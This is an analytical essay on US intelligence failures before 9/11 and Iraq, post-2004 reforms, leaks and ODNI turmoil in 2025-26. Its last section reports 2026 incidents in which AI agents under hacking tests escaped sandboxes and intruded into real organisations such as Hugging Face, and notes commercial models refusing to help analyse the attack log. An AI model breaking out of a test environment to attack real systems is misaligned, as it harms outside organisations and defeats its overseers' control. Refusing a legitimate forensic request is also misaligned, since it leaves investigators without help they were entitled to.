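Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in Bush's White House, praised the history in the first nine chapters but not the diagnosis. Falkenrath (2004) argued in *The 9/11 Commission Report* that the four failures neither explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks nor identify which officials were responsible. This criticism is fair for the findings about imagination and policy. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had acted on it immediately.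 The finding about management is stronger because it identifies specific steps that one person could have taken in January 2000.

Putting someone in charge does not guarantee that agencies will act together or reach the right conclusion. In December 1998 George Tenet, who nominally led all the agencies, wrote "We are at war" in a memo on al-Qaeda and demanded that they spare no resources. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies because they believed they were already doing all they could. Four years later, John McLaughlin's assistant called a meeting to settle whether Curveball was reliable, heard both sides and wrongly decided that he was.

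### Assumptions nobody tested

The WMD Commission's letter to President Bush gave three main causes for the error on Iraq. The agencies had failed to collect good information, had made serious mistakes in analysing what they did collect, and had not made clear how much of their judgement was assumption.

Sharing could have done nothing about the first of these. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own on Iraq's weapons programmes, and in 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi sources on any subject. One senior policymaker told the WMD Commission that the agencies had been "running on fumes".

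With so little evidence, the analysts started from Iraq's past. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and failed to account for its old stocks. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than that. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to adopt the working hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding weapons. But analysts became so sure of this hypothesis that they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did not have them.

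The assumption spread to intelligence collectors. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. One explained that Iraq would never admit this, because in the Middle East doing so would be tantamount to suicide. Collectors tended to treat such statements as disinformation and did not always pursue people who might have told them more. These sources were the Iraq case's closest equivalent to the unused leads of 2001.

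The WMD Commission also described a mistake it called layering, in which analysts build one judgement on another and leave out the doubts about the first. A senior analyst said that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports on germ weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably doing the same with the other. If a conclusion depends on three steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right provided the one before it is, the chance that all three are right is about 51 per cent. An analyst who states only the last step, and remembers it as 80 per cent likely, makes the conclusion sound much more certain than it is.

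The WMD Commission argued that the October 2002 estimate would still have been wrong, but "far more defensible", if the agencies had said openly that they were mostly inferring from Iraq's past conduct. The estimate would probably also have been easier to correct, because readers who knew that the judgement was an inference from the 1990s would have had more reason to ask for a new one when the UN inspectors returned and found nothing.

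The commission recommended groups of analysts "licensed to be troublesome", who would argue against the prevailing view, and better checks on sources. It also told the president that policymakers should press the agencies, "sometimes to the point of discomfort". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected to this advice because the commission had not examined what policymakers did, so nobody could say whether the agencies had needed more pressure or had already had too much. The objection is sound, but it does not undermine the findings about sources, which rest on the agencies' own reports and messages.

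### Three clues and one plotter

An invented example shows how much combining true clues can achieve. Suppose one person among 10,000 is planning an attack. The three clues are a trip to a certain country, a call to a suspicious telephone number and flying lessons paid for in cash. Each clue applies to 80 per cent of plotters and 4 per cent of everyone else. The clues are independent, so an innocent person who fits one is no more likely than other innocent people to fit another.

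An agency that knows about only one clue will flag about 400 innocent people (4 per cent of 9,999). It also has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the plotter, but he would be one name in a list of about 400. Three agencies with one clue each would have three such lists.

If they compare lists, an average of about 0.64 innocent people will appear on all three (9,999 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04). The plotter will appear on all three with a probability of 0.512 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chance that somebody on all three lists is the plotter is then 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.64), or about 44 per cent.

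| Who gets flagged | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance of flagging the plotter | Chance that a flagged person is the plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with one particular clue | 400 | 80% | 0.2% |
| Anyone with at least two of the three | 47 | 90% | 2% |
| Anyone with all three | 0.64 | 51% | 44% |

No agency could have got from 0.2 per cent to 44 per cent by studying only its own list, however carefully. But the strictest rule, which requires every clue, misses about half of all plotters, because a real plotter often doesn't show one of them. Accepting any two clues catches nine plotters in ten but means investigating about 47 innocent people. Which rule is better depends on how much an investigation costs and how bad the attack would be, and combining the lists cannot settle that. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats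 warning as a decision of this sort, in which the analyst must choose between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more while the crisis keeps changing.

The result also depends heavily on the clues being independent. If an innocent person with one clue has a 30 per cent chance of having a second, and one with two has a 30 per cent chance of having the third, about 36 innocent people will have all three. The chance that a person with all three is the plotter then drops from 44 per cent to 1.4 per cent. The Phoenix memo and the Oklahoma pilot's observation may not be independent, because the low prices of American flight schools could explain both.

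The size of the population searched also matters. With 20 plotters among 100 million people, about 6,400 innocent people would show all three of the original, independent clues, along with about ten of the plotters. The information on Mihdhar and Hazmi was much more valuable than the summer's other leads because it named them, so nobody needed to pick them out of a large population.

### Three reports and one source

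The second invented example is closer to Iraq. Analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a biological weapons factory. Then three reports arrive saying that it does. Each report is five times more likely to arrive if the factory exists than if it doesn't.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Each independent report multiplies the first number by five, so three of them give 125 to 4, or 97 per cent. But if all three repeat what one man said, they count as one report, and the odds are 5 to 4, or 56 per cent.

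Now suppose there is an even chance that this man is a fabricator. A fabricator would tell this story with a probability of 0.5 whether or not the factory existed. An honest source would tell it with a probability of 0.5 if the factory existed and 0.1 if it didn't, perhaps because he had misunderstood something. The overall probability of hearing the story is therefore 0.5 if the factory exists and 0.3, the average of 0.5 and 0.1, if it doesn't. The story is now only 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7, times as likely if the factory exists as if it doesn't. The odds that the factory exists are then 5 to 12, a probability of 29 per cent.

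| What the analyst knows about the three reports | Analyst who began at 20% | Analyst who began at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| They come from three independent sources | 97% | 99.8% |
| They all repeat one source | 56% | 95% |
| They all repeat one source, who may well be a fabricator | 29% | 87% |

The wording of the reports could be identical in every row. Sending them to more people would not change the answer, but learning a few facts about the source lowers it from 97 per cent to 29.

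The right-hand column helps explain why the warnings about Curveball had so little effect at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons analysis centre. An analyst who was 80 per cent sure before seeing the evidence would be 95 per cent sure after it. Learning that the source might be a fabricator would lower that only to 87 per cent, and the analyst would probably write much the same assessment.

An analyst who strongly believes the story also has less reason to suspect the person who tells it. In the example, a fabricator is more likely than an honest source to tell the story, so hearing it should make an analyst more suspicious. For the analyst who began at 20 per cent, the chance that the source is a fabricator rises from 50 to 74 per cent. For the one who began at 80 per cent, it rises only to 54 per cent, because he already expected an honest source to say something similar.

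In practice, analysts often could not tell which row of the table applied. The WMD Commission found that most CIA reports from human sources did not show whether a series came from one person or several. Foreign services also exchanged reports without identifying the sources. This sharing did harm because two services could rely on the same person and each take the other's report as confirmation. The commission thought this was one reason so many Western services agreed about Iraq.

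Passing on the provenance of reports puts sources at risk, but the two corrections in the table need different amounts of detail. Putting the same code number on all of one man's reports would be enough to stop readers counting him three times. Lowering the figure from 56 per cent to 29 requires somebody to pass on the doubts themselves.

### The four steps against surprise attack

Combining clues is easier if analysts know beforehand which ones matter. US intelligence had developed four-step methods for this purpose since Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine an attack, list its signs, look for them and prepare defences.

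The agencies had used such methods on al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the 9/11 Commission found no sign that they regularly used them on its other possible means of attack. It concluded that the methods "were not really tried", not that they had failed. It believed that analysts who had studied an aircraft attack from the terrorists' side would soon have seen that the hardest part was finding someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet.

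Before 9/11, US intelligence agencies had some reports of plots to use aircraft as weapons. In August 1998, they received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash an aircraft into the World Trade Center. In September, a man walked into an American consulate in East Asia with a story about flying an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate either report. The military command responsible for air defence considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but planners dropped the idea, partly because they thought it too unrealistic.

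Nobody can test whether the method would have worked. Analysts in 1999 would have had to write lists for truck bombs, boats and poisoned water as well as for airliners, and each list would have produced false alarms. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one of many speculative theories, at a time when there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism. The methods had also been developed to watch the Soviet Union, which could not have moved an army without revealing much more than nineteen men with plane tickets did.

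Analysts used a very similar method on Iraq, treating the Samarra-type tanker truck as an indicator of chemical weapons, and raised a false alarm. An indicator is useful only if it is rare when nothing is wrong, as the 4 per cent in the first example represents. Water tankers are not rare at ammunition depots, so the truck was a poor indicator. Suspected extremists rarely train on airliner simulators, so the method would probably have worked better in the summer of 2001, but only if somebody had already put flight training on the list.

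### Signals, noise and hindsight

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account of why warnings go unheeded. American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, yet the attack was a surprise. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which point to what the enemy is going to do, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading signs around them. Anyone can pick out the signals afterwards, but before the event, she wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The 9/11 Commission quoted that sentence as a caution to itself.

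*Connecting the Dots* (Gladwell, 2003), published in the month the Iraq war began, opens with the lead-up to the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. That autumn, Syria massed tanks on its border with Israel, Egypt called up thousands of reservists and moved artillery into offensive positions, and part of the Soviet fleet left port. Israeli officers had seen some of these signs earlier that year, when Egypt mobilised without attacking, so the coming war was less obvious to them than it looks when the signs are listed together.

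Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, criticised the 9/11 Commission in a review of its report, quoted in *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*. He wrote that hindsight makes missed opportunities easy to find, which tempts people to blame systemic failures that reorganisation can fix. The real causes might have been bad luck, the enemy's skill, or the difficulty of protecting an almost infinite number of targets. According to Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, Posner's later book on the subject concludes that the country has probably already reached the limits of what it can do to prevent such attacks.

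One way to allow for hindsight is to ask whether anyone saw a clue's importance at the time. By that test, Posner's objection is strong for the Phoenix memo, which its author marked "routine", and for the idea that someone should have deduced the plot from the summer's threat reports. It is weak for the handling of Mihdhar's visa, because an FBI agent at the CIA began drafting a notice about it within hours, and for Moussaoui's case, because the FBI's Minneapolis office said in August 2001 that he was planning a terrorist act.

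Hindsight also distorts the Iraq case. The sources who said that Iraq had no weapons now seem obviously right, but Iraq had spent years feeding false information to American collectors, and it would have wanted them to hear the same thing if it had been hiding weapons. The Energy Department's objections to the aluminium tube evidence and Margaret Henoch's objections to Curveball are different, because they included reasons that colleagues could have checked before the war.

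The historical record also underrepresents successful warnings. Grabo pointed out in *Warning Intelligence* that a successful warning may go unnoticed even inside the government, because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Anyone who studies only Pearl Harbor, 1973 and 2001 will conclude that warning hardly ever works.

### How much better analysis could prevent

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought many of the causes were dilemmas that nobody can resolve. He also thought the usual remedies, including devil's advocates, merging organisations and worst-case analysis, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

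Iraq was an example of the last. Analysts told the WMD Commission that the approaching war had pushed them towards assuming the worst, since American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. This was understandable after the underestimate of 1990, but it produced an overestimate. Some of the damage was avoidable, because the October 2002 estimate could have told readers that it leaned towards the worst case, but did not. A paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda by the CIA's Counterterrorist Center did include such a warning, saying that it was deliberately aggressive in drawing connections. Some of Betts's dilemmas cannot be solved, but analysts can at least tell readers which way they have leaned.

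Betts also thought that major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. This explanation fits the administration's claims about Iraq and al-Qaeda fairly well, but not the claims about Iraq's weapons, where the agencies' main estimate was itself wrong.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, doubted that good methods would have led to the right answer on Iraq. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors and endured years of sanctions, and the natural explanation was that he had something to hide. Jervis argued that analysts believed weak reports because the reports fitted this plausible explanation, much as in the right-hand column of the table. Better work would have left the agencies less certain, but they would probably still have thought that Iraq had weapons.

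The WMD Commission blamed analysts for never considering that Saddam might have disarmed and be hiding the fact, but it did not think that doing so would likely have changed their conclusion. Other Arab governments thought he had kept his weapons, and so, apparently, did his own senior officers. The Iraq Survey Group's explanation was that he needed to satisfy the world enough to get the sanctions lifted while looking strong at home and to his neighbours.

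If Jervis is right, better handling of the evidence could at most have produced an honest assessment that Iraq probably had WMD. That would have given Congress and the public a different document to debate. Studying the analysts cannot show whether it would have stopped the war, because that depended on Bush and his advisers.

Amy Zegart, who studies organisations, argued in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and FBI saw the terrorist threat growing through the 1990s but failed to adapt to it. Their structures, habits and career incentives worked against change, and politicians had little to gain from forcing it on them. This partly answers Posner, because people had pointed out the agencies' weaknesses before the attacks. The WMD Commission found that successive panels had identified some of the same faults, usually to little effect, and insiders admitted that the agencies had "an almost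 perfect record of resisting external recommendations". The CIA eventually decided to create a branch for strategic assessments of terrorism, and its chief reported for duty on 10 September 2001.

Zegart's argument explains the agencies' slowness better than their errors. The same agencies that were wrong about Iraq judged Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes correctly. The WMD Commission attributed this largely to new collection methods, including penetrating the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology.

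Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tried to correct for the lopsided record by comparing failures with successes. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet was heading and the admiral in command believed them. He also compared terrorist attacks with foiled plots. He concluded that general warnings rarely prevent attacks, even when they are correct, and that prevention requires a warning about a particular attack and a decision-maker who is ready to listen. He disagreed with Wohlstetter about Pearl Harbor, arguing that the problem was more a lack of precise signals than an excess of noise.

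The events before September 2001 fit Dahl's account well. A 1995 intelligence estimate predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable. Six years later, Tenet and Clarke still had only general warnings, while desk officers and field agents had the specific leads. On Dahl's account, the best argument for combining evidence is that it can turn a general warning into a name, a flight school or an address that somebody can act on.

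But Curveball's false story also met both of Dahl's conditions, because it was specific and the people who heard it were eager to listen.

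## The reforms and how they performed

Congress passed the first reform, the USA PATRIOT Act, in October 2001. It allowed the government to seek a FISA warrant if foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the search, rather than the primary purpose, and let intelligence agents consult prosecutors. The FISA court tried to keep part of the wall between them, but an appeals court overruled it in November 2002, and the wall ended. Removing the wall earlier would not have led the CIA to share what it knew about Mihdhar's visa, which it had kept in its own cables for other reasons.

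Most of the other changes came from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, or from directives issued under it.

### A director, a center and a shared system

The 9/11 Commission had asked for a national intelligence director who would receive the agencies' money, distribute it and move it when priorities changed. The act created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to lead all the agencies and advise the president, and separated that job from running the CIA. But the Defense Department kept its agencies. Without a department's consent, the DNI could take less than $150 million a year from it, and less than 5 per cent of its intelligence budget. The commission had recognised that under its own proposal, a director without a large agency to run might have "a weaker base of support".

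The act also set up the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) under the DNI, with analysts from many agencies. The commission had explained the idea with a hypothetical case that closely resembles the events of January 2000. In it, the NSA discovers that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The center works out who he is, asks the CIA to follow him abroad and the Department of Homeland Security to watch the borders, brings in the FBI, and changes the plan as he moves. The agencies still run the operations, but the center has to keep track of the case throughout.

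The act required the president to create an "Information Sharing Environment", a set of common rules and linked systems through which federal, state and local agencies and private companies would share terrorism information. The WMD Commission, reporting three months later, doubted that it would work. The DNI, the head of the NCTC and a new "program manager" had overlapping duties, and the program manager had a two-year term and no budget authority over the agencies. A member of the council that drafted the first plan called it a "plan to make a plan". The commission also objected to limiting the system to terrorism, because analysts looking for terrorists need to search files that have no obvious connection to terrorism.

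It called for one official to be responsible for both sharing and security. The people who promoted sharing and those who guarded secrets had reported through separate chains of command that met only near the top. Small disputes went unresolved, and large ones went to senior managers who had little time for them.

The WMD Commission objected to the word "sharing" because it implies that the collector owns the information. It preferred "information access" or "information integration" but kept using "sharing" to avoid confusion. In practice, an analyst would no longer have to show why he needed a report. Instead, a collector who wanted to keep it out of the shared system would have to show why that was clearly in the national interest.

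A directive of January 2009 adopted much of this. It calls the agencies "stewards" of their information and requires them to let cleared analysts elsewhere discover that a report exists, even if they cannot open it. Those analysts can then request the contents, and the DNI's office can settle disputes. The commission had compared such a system to a library catalogue that lists books in the reserved stacks. The system probably helps least with operational cables like those about Mihdhar's visa, because agencies have the strongest reasons to keep other analysts from discovering them.

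### Sending the content without losing the source

The 9/11 Commission wanted a report's content separated from information about its source so that more people could read the content, but the WMD Commission, after studying Curveball, wanted readers to learn more about the source.

In its 2005 chapter *Analysis*, the WMD Commission described analysts as "security gatekeepers" who had to reveal enough about a source for policymakers to evaluate the reporting, but not enough to identify anyone.

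The later rules try to do this by describing the source instead of identifying him. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2007 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that was last rewritten in 2015, requires a numbered endnote for every source a judgement depends on. A "source descriptor" covers whatever affects that source's credibility, such as his access, motives, possible bias and whether anyone has validated him. The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement on the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most and which really corroborate one another.

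A descriptor for Curveball might have read: "The source is an engineer who says he worked on the project. A foreign service controls access to him, and nobody has verified his account. He was seeking asylum when he began to report." This wording reveals neither his name nor the country he was in. A summary statement could have added that he had supplied about 100 of the 103 reports on the mobile factories.

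The directive has a weakness in cases like Curveball's, because it conveys a doubt about a source only if someone has recorded it in the source documents or an analyst chooses to raise it. Analysts must take the descriptor from those documents, and must disclose and explain any substantial change. In 2002 most of the doubts about Curveball were in conversations and internal emails, not in the DIA's reports. An analyst at WINPAC could have added them, but the analysts there believed him.

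A reader also learns less about the sources as the audience grows.

| Version of an assessment | What the reader learns about the sources |
|---|---|
| Full classified version | Endnotes and descriptors, and usually a summary of the sources' strengths and weaknesses |
| Copy for readers with lower clearances | The same information, modified or, if necessary, removed |
| Version for the public | Nothing |

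Agencies often reach the middle group with a "tearline", a passage that repeats the substance of a report in a form that less highly cleared readers may see. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) asks for tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects the source, and for sourcing that lets readers find and retrieve the original. A tearline can therefore include a reference to the fuller report, which readers with the right clearance can look up. But the reference normally identifies the report, not the person who supplied the information. Two reports from one man have different references, so readers can learn only from the descriptor or the summary that they should not count him twice.

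The public gets none of this, so someone reading a modern equivalent of the CIA's October 2002 paper on Iraq would know no more about who had said what than readers did then.

The WMD Commission had also wanted a system that would electronically flag a withdrawn report, both in the report itself and in every assessment that cited it. Legal databases had tracked similar changes for decades. The DIA had attached no such flag to the INC fabricator's report. The sourcing directive requires an unambiguous identifier in every citation, which makes it possible to trace the assessments that cite a withdrawn report, but it does not require anyone to flag them or the report.

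A companion directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, say what follows if it is wrong, and consider other explanations. These rules address almost all the faults of the October 2002 estimate. The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because the two measure different things. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, while a judgement that a country probably has a weapon may deserve little confidence because it depends on one poor source.

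In one respect, the standards differ in emphasis from the WMD Commission. The commission thought the most damaging fault in analysts' methods, by far, was failing to say when they had too little information for a defensible judgement. Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst can satisfy both by giving a judgement and admitting low confidence in it, but a manager who wants a firm answer can cite the directive to press for one.

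Enforcement starts inside the agencies, which review their own assessments. An official at ODNI hears complaints about bias or politicisation in confidence, but analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. Under that rule, a WINPAC analyst in 2003 would normally have had to complain first to the organisation that was telling the doubters to leave. The directive lets analysts go straight to ODNI if they believe their own agency would not keep the complaint confidential.

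### The bomber on Flight 253

The best-known test of the new system came on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with nearly 300 people on board. The explosive in his underwear caught fire but did not detonate, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

Five weeks earlier, Abdulmutallab's father, a prominent banker, had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria and said he feared that his son had come under the influence of extremists and was in Yemen. The embassy told Washington, and the NCTC put Abdulmutallab's name in its central database. American intelligence had also picked up talk among al-Qaeda members in Yemen of using a Nigerian in an attack. The State Department at first overlooked Abdulmutallab's valid US visa because somebody had misspelt his name.

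| List in late 2009 | Approximate number of names | Was Abdulmutallab on it? |
|---|---|---|
| NCTC database of known and suspected terrorists | 550,000 | Yes |
| Government-wide terrorist watchlist | 400,000 | No |
| People to search more thoroughly at airports | 14,000 | No |
| People barred from flying | 4,000 | No |

The White House review, published in January 2010, concluded that the government had enough information to have potentially disrupted the plot, and that the analysts who needed this information had access to it but had not put it together. Watchlist staff had not searched all the databases available to them, and the computer systems did little to flag related reports.

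The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of May 2010 listed 14 points of failure. A few were old-style stovepiping: the CIA did not send out one important report until after the attack, and some FBI analysts could not open relevant reports because their computers were misconfigured. Most were failures to search, connect reports or act. Analysts had concentrated on the danger to Americans in Yemen and paid less attention to a possible attack on the United States itself, much as their predecessors had focused on threats overseas in the summer of 2001. The committee also found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, although the 9/11 Commission had proposed the NCTC for that purpose.

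Michael Leiter, who headed the center, told senators in January 2010 that each day it reviewed thousands of names and added more than 350 people to the watchlist, nearly all on much more damning information than it had about Abdulmutallab. This is a serious defence, because a father's worry is weak evidence when half a million people are already in the database. But the father had given a name, and the talk in Yemen had revealed a nationality. Nobody searched for Nigerians linked to Yemen who held US visas, though that search should have produced a far shorter list.

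The embassy's warning reached the NCTC within days, an improvement on 2000, when the CIA told neither the FBI nor the watchlist staff about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. But no one was assigned to follow the warning up. After the attack, the NCTC formed teams to pursue leads that did not yet amount to a plot, and officials made it easier to add people to the watchlist. By early 2012 the no-fly list had about 21,000 names, more than five times as many as before the attack. A longer list catches more people like Abdulmutallab, but it also keeps more innocent people off aeroplanes.

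### Manning, Teixeira and the cost of access

The opposite failure came within months. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, copied more than 700,000 files from military networks and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. The files included about 392,000 field reports from Iraq and 251,287 State Department cables. Manning carried some of them out of the building on a rewritable CD labelled as music.

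The cables were accessible because of the push to share information. The State Department had put them in a database on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified up to Secret, so that soldiers and analysts could use embassy reporting. A junior analyst working on Iraq could read what embassies on other continents were telling Washington. About 6 per cent of the leaked cables were Secret and more than half were unclassified, but together they showed in detail how American diplomats worked and whom they talked to.

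Both commissions had proposed monitoring along with wider access. The 9/11 Commission wanted every query for further details to leave an audit trail. In 2005 the WMD Commission recommended software to detect users making unusual searches, and suggested terminals with "no ability to write to a CD". It said that all these technologies were already on the market. The agencies opened the files to many more people before installing the safeguards, and Manning's bulk copying set off no alarm. The leak is therefore better evidence against unmonitored access than against wider access itself.

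Monitoring has limits too. It shows that someone has opened an unusual number of files, but an analyst following a lead across several countries may look much the same. An alarm may also come too late if it goes off after the copying has started.

The government then tightened access. The State Department disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet, so military analysts lost access to it, including some who had used it properly. The Defense Department disabled copying to removable media on most SIPRNet computers but left it enabled on about 12 per cent for operational reasons. An executive order in October 2011 created an insider-threat task force and a committee to oversee both information sharing and protection, roughly the combination the WMD Commission had wanted six years earlier.

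The harm from Manning's disclosures is hard to measure. At the sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's damage review could not name anyone killed because of them. That does not account for people who stopped talking to American officials, which would seldom be recorded.

The case of Jack Teixeira showed in 2023 that the safeguards were still incomplete. Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had access to a Top Secret network through his work. He posted documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects on Discord, a chat service, although he had no need to know what they contained. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit knew of as many as four instances of suspicious behaviour, but some of them did not tell security officials all they knew, so warnings about him stayed within the unit.

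### The Director's office in 2025 and 2026

ODNI was always open to the criticism that it had become another layer of bureaucracy. The 9/11 Commission had imagined a director with a staff of "several hundred people", not counting the counterterrorism center. When President Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, the office had about 2,000 people, including those at the NCTC and other centers. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed limiting it to 650 full-time employees.

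MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to cut her office's workforce by nearly half. More than 500 people had already left. The plan moved the work of three centers, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, into other parts of the office.

Gabbard left in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no background in national security, became acting director. According to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, his first cuts removed 51 people, none from the counterterrorism group. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reported in July that the office had shrunk to little more than half its former size. DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI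 staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026) reported that a fifth round of cuts was under way on 28 July, but Pulte did not say how many people it affected.

Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees accepted that there was room for reductions, but they objected to large ones after the cuts of 2025 and to an acting director making them. Headcount is a poor measure of how well agencies share intelligence. Most of the people Pulte removed in June were on loan from other agencies and went back to them, so the government kept their skills. But it lost the arrangement that had them working with colleagues from other agencies, which was the office's purpose.

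The effect was clearest at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates. According to The Spokesman-Review, about 20 of its people had left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, Reuters, 3 November 2026) reported that the CIA had stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, during a feud with Gabbard's office, and had resumed work on some of them only in recent months. The council had relied on CIA analysts as its main authors, especially on Iran and Russia. The 9/11 Commission had foreseen this weakness in a director without an agency of his own.

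NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, another version of the Reuters story, includes the agencies' replies. The CIA said it "participates fully" in the council's process, and an ODNI official said output was close to its historical level. Neither reply fully answers the claim, because an agency can take part in the process without writing papers, and a normal number of papers could still leave out the most important subject. Five current and former officials said none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran, which began with American and Israeli attacks in February 2026.

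The NCTC kept most of its staff, but two former officials quoted in the same story said the FBI withheld some intelligence from it for several weeks in late 2025. The center's head, Joe Kent, had tried to investigate the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, and FBI leaders thought he was exceeding his authority. The 2004 act leaves purely domestic terrorism outside the center's main task, but that was a reason to exclude the center only from that case. If the officials are right, the FBI could still withhold information as leverage in a dispute two decades after the reforms, and neither the law nor the directives stopped it immediately.

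Congress also briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some analysts now avoided conclusions that the White House would dislike. If so, wider access to reports would not help, because those conclusions would be missing from them.

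This account comes from reporters' interviews, mostly with unnamed officials, some of whom had lost in the disputes they described. It is weaker evidence than the files and interviews the two commissions obtained under official authority. The cuts and the change of course that followed are better established because both sides acknowledge them.

Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, became director in August 2026 and resumed briefings to Congress on threats to elections. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, citing The New York Times, reported that he wanted to return the office to coordinating the 18 agencies. In November, Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) quoted an NBC News report that he was asking some former staff to come back. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026)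 reported that the effort focused on people the office had sent back to their home agencies.

By late November Clayton was also acting national cyber director and chairman of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission had complained that the head of US intelligence held three jobs at once and usually neglected the job of managing the agencies together.

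## AI agent incidents of 2026 and who held the evidence

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task on its own, for instance by writing and running code. In 2026, agents from several leading developers got into the computer systems of outside organisations, mostly during tests of their hacking skill. Nobody had intended them to attack real organisations. Developers run such tests in closed environments called sandboxes and switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure a model's full ability.

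AI agents leave better records than spies do, because a developer can keep a transcript of the commands an agent ran and the reasoning it wrote. Somebody therefore usually had good evidence of these incidents from the start, but the evidence often took weeks or months to reach a person who could use it.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When those running the agents knew | When others learned of it |
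|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself; the public learned of it on 16 July and of OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | Affected organisations from 27 July; public on 30 July |
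| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | Public in September |
| OpenAI, outside evaluator's test | Before late July | By late July | Public on 4 August |
| Meta, outside evaluator's test | Before late July | By late July | Public on 5 August |
| Google, three incidents | May | End of July | Public on 18 September |
| UK AI Security Institute, 10 test runs | 25–28 July | By 4 August | Public on 4 August |

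### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and had run the attack from start to finish. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions, which they had used to work out the sequence of events and which passwords and keys the attacker had touched. They did not know whose agents these were or which model powered them. They had reported the break-in to the police.

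The company had also had trouble analyzing its own evidence. When it gave the log to commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a freely available model on its own computers.

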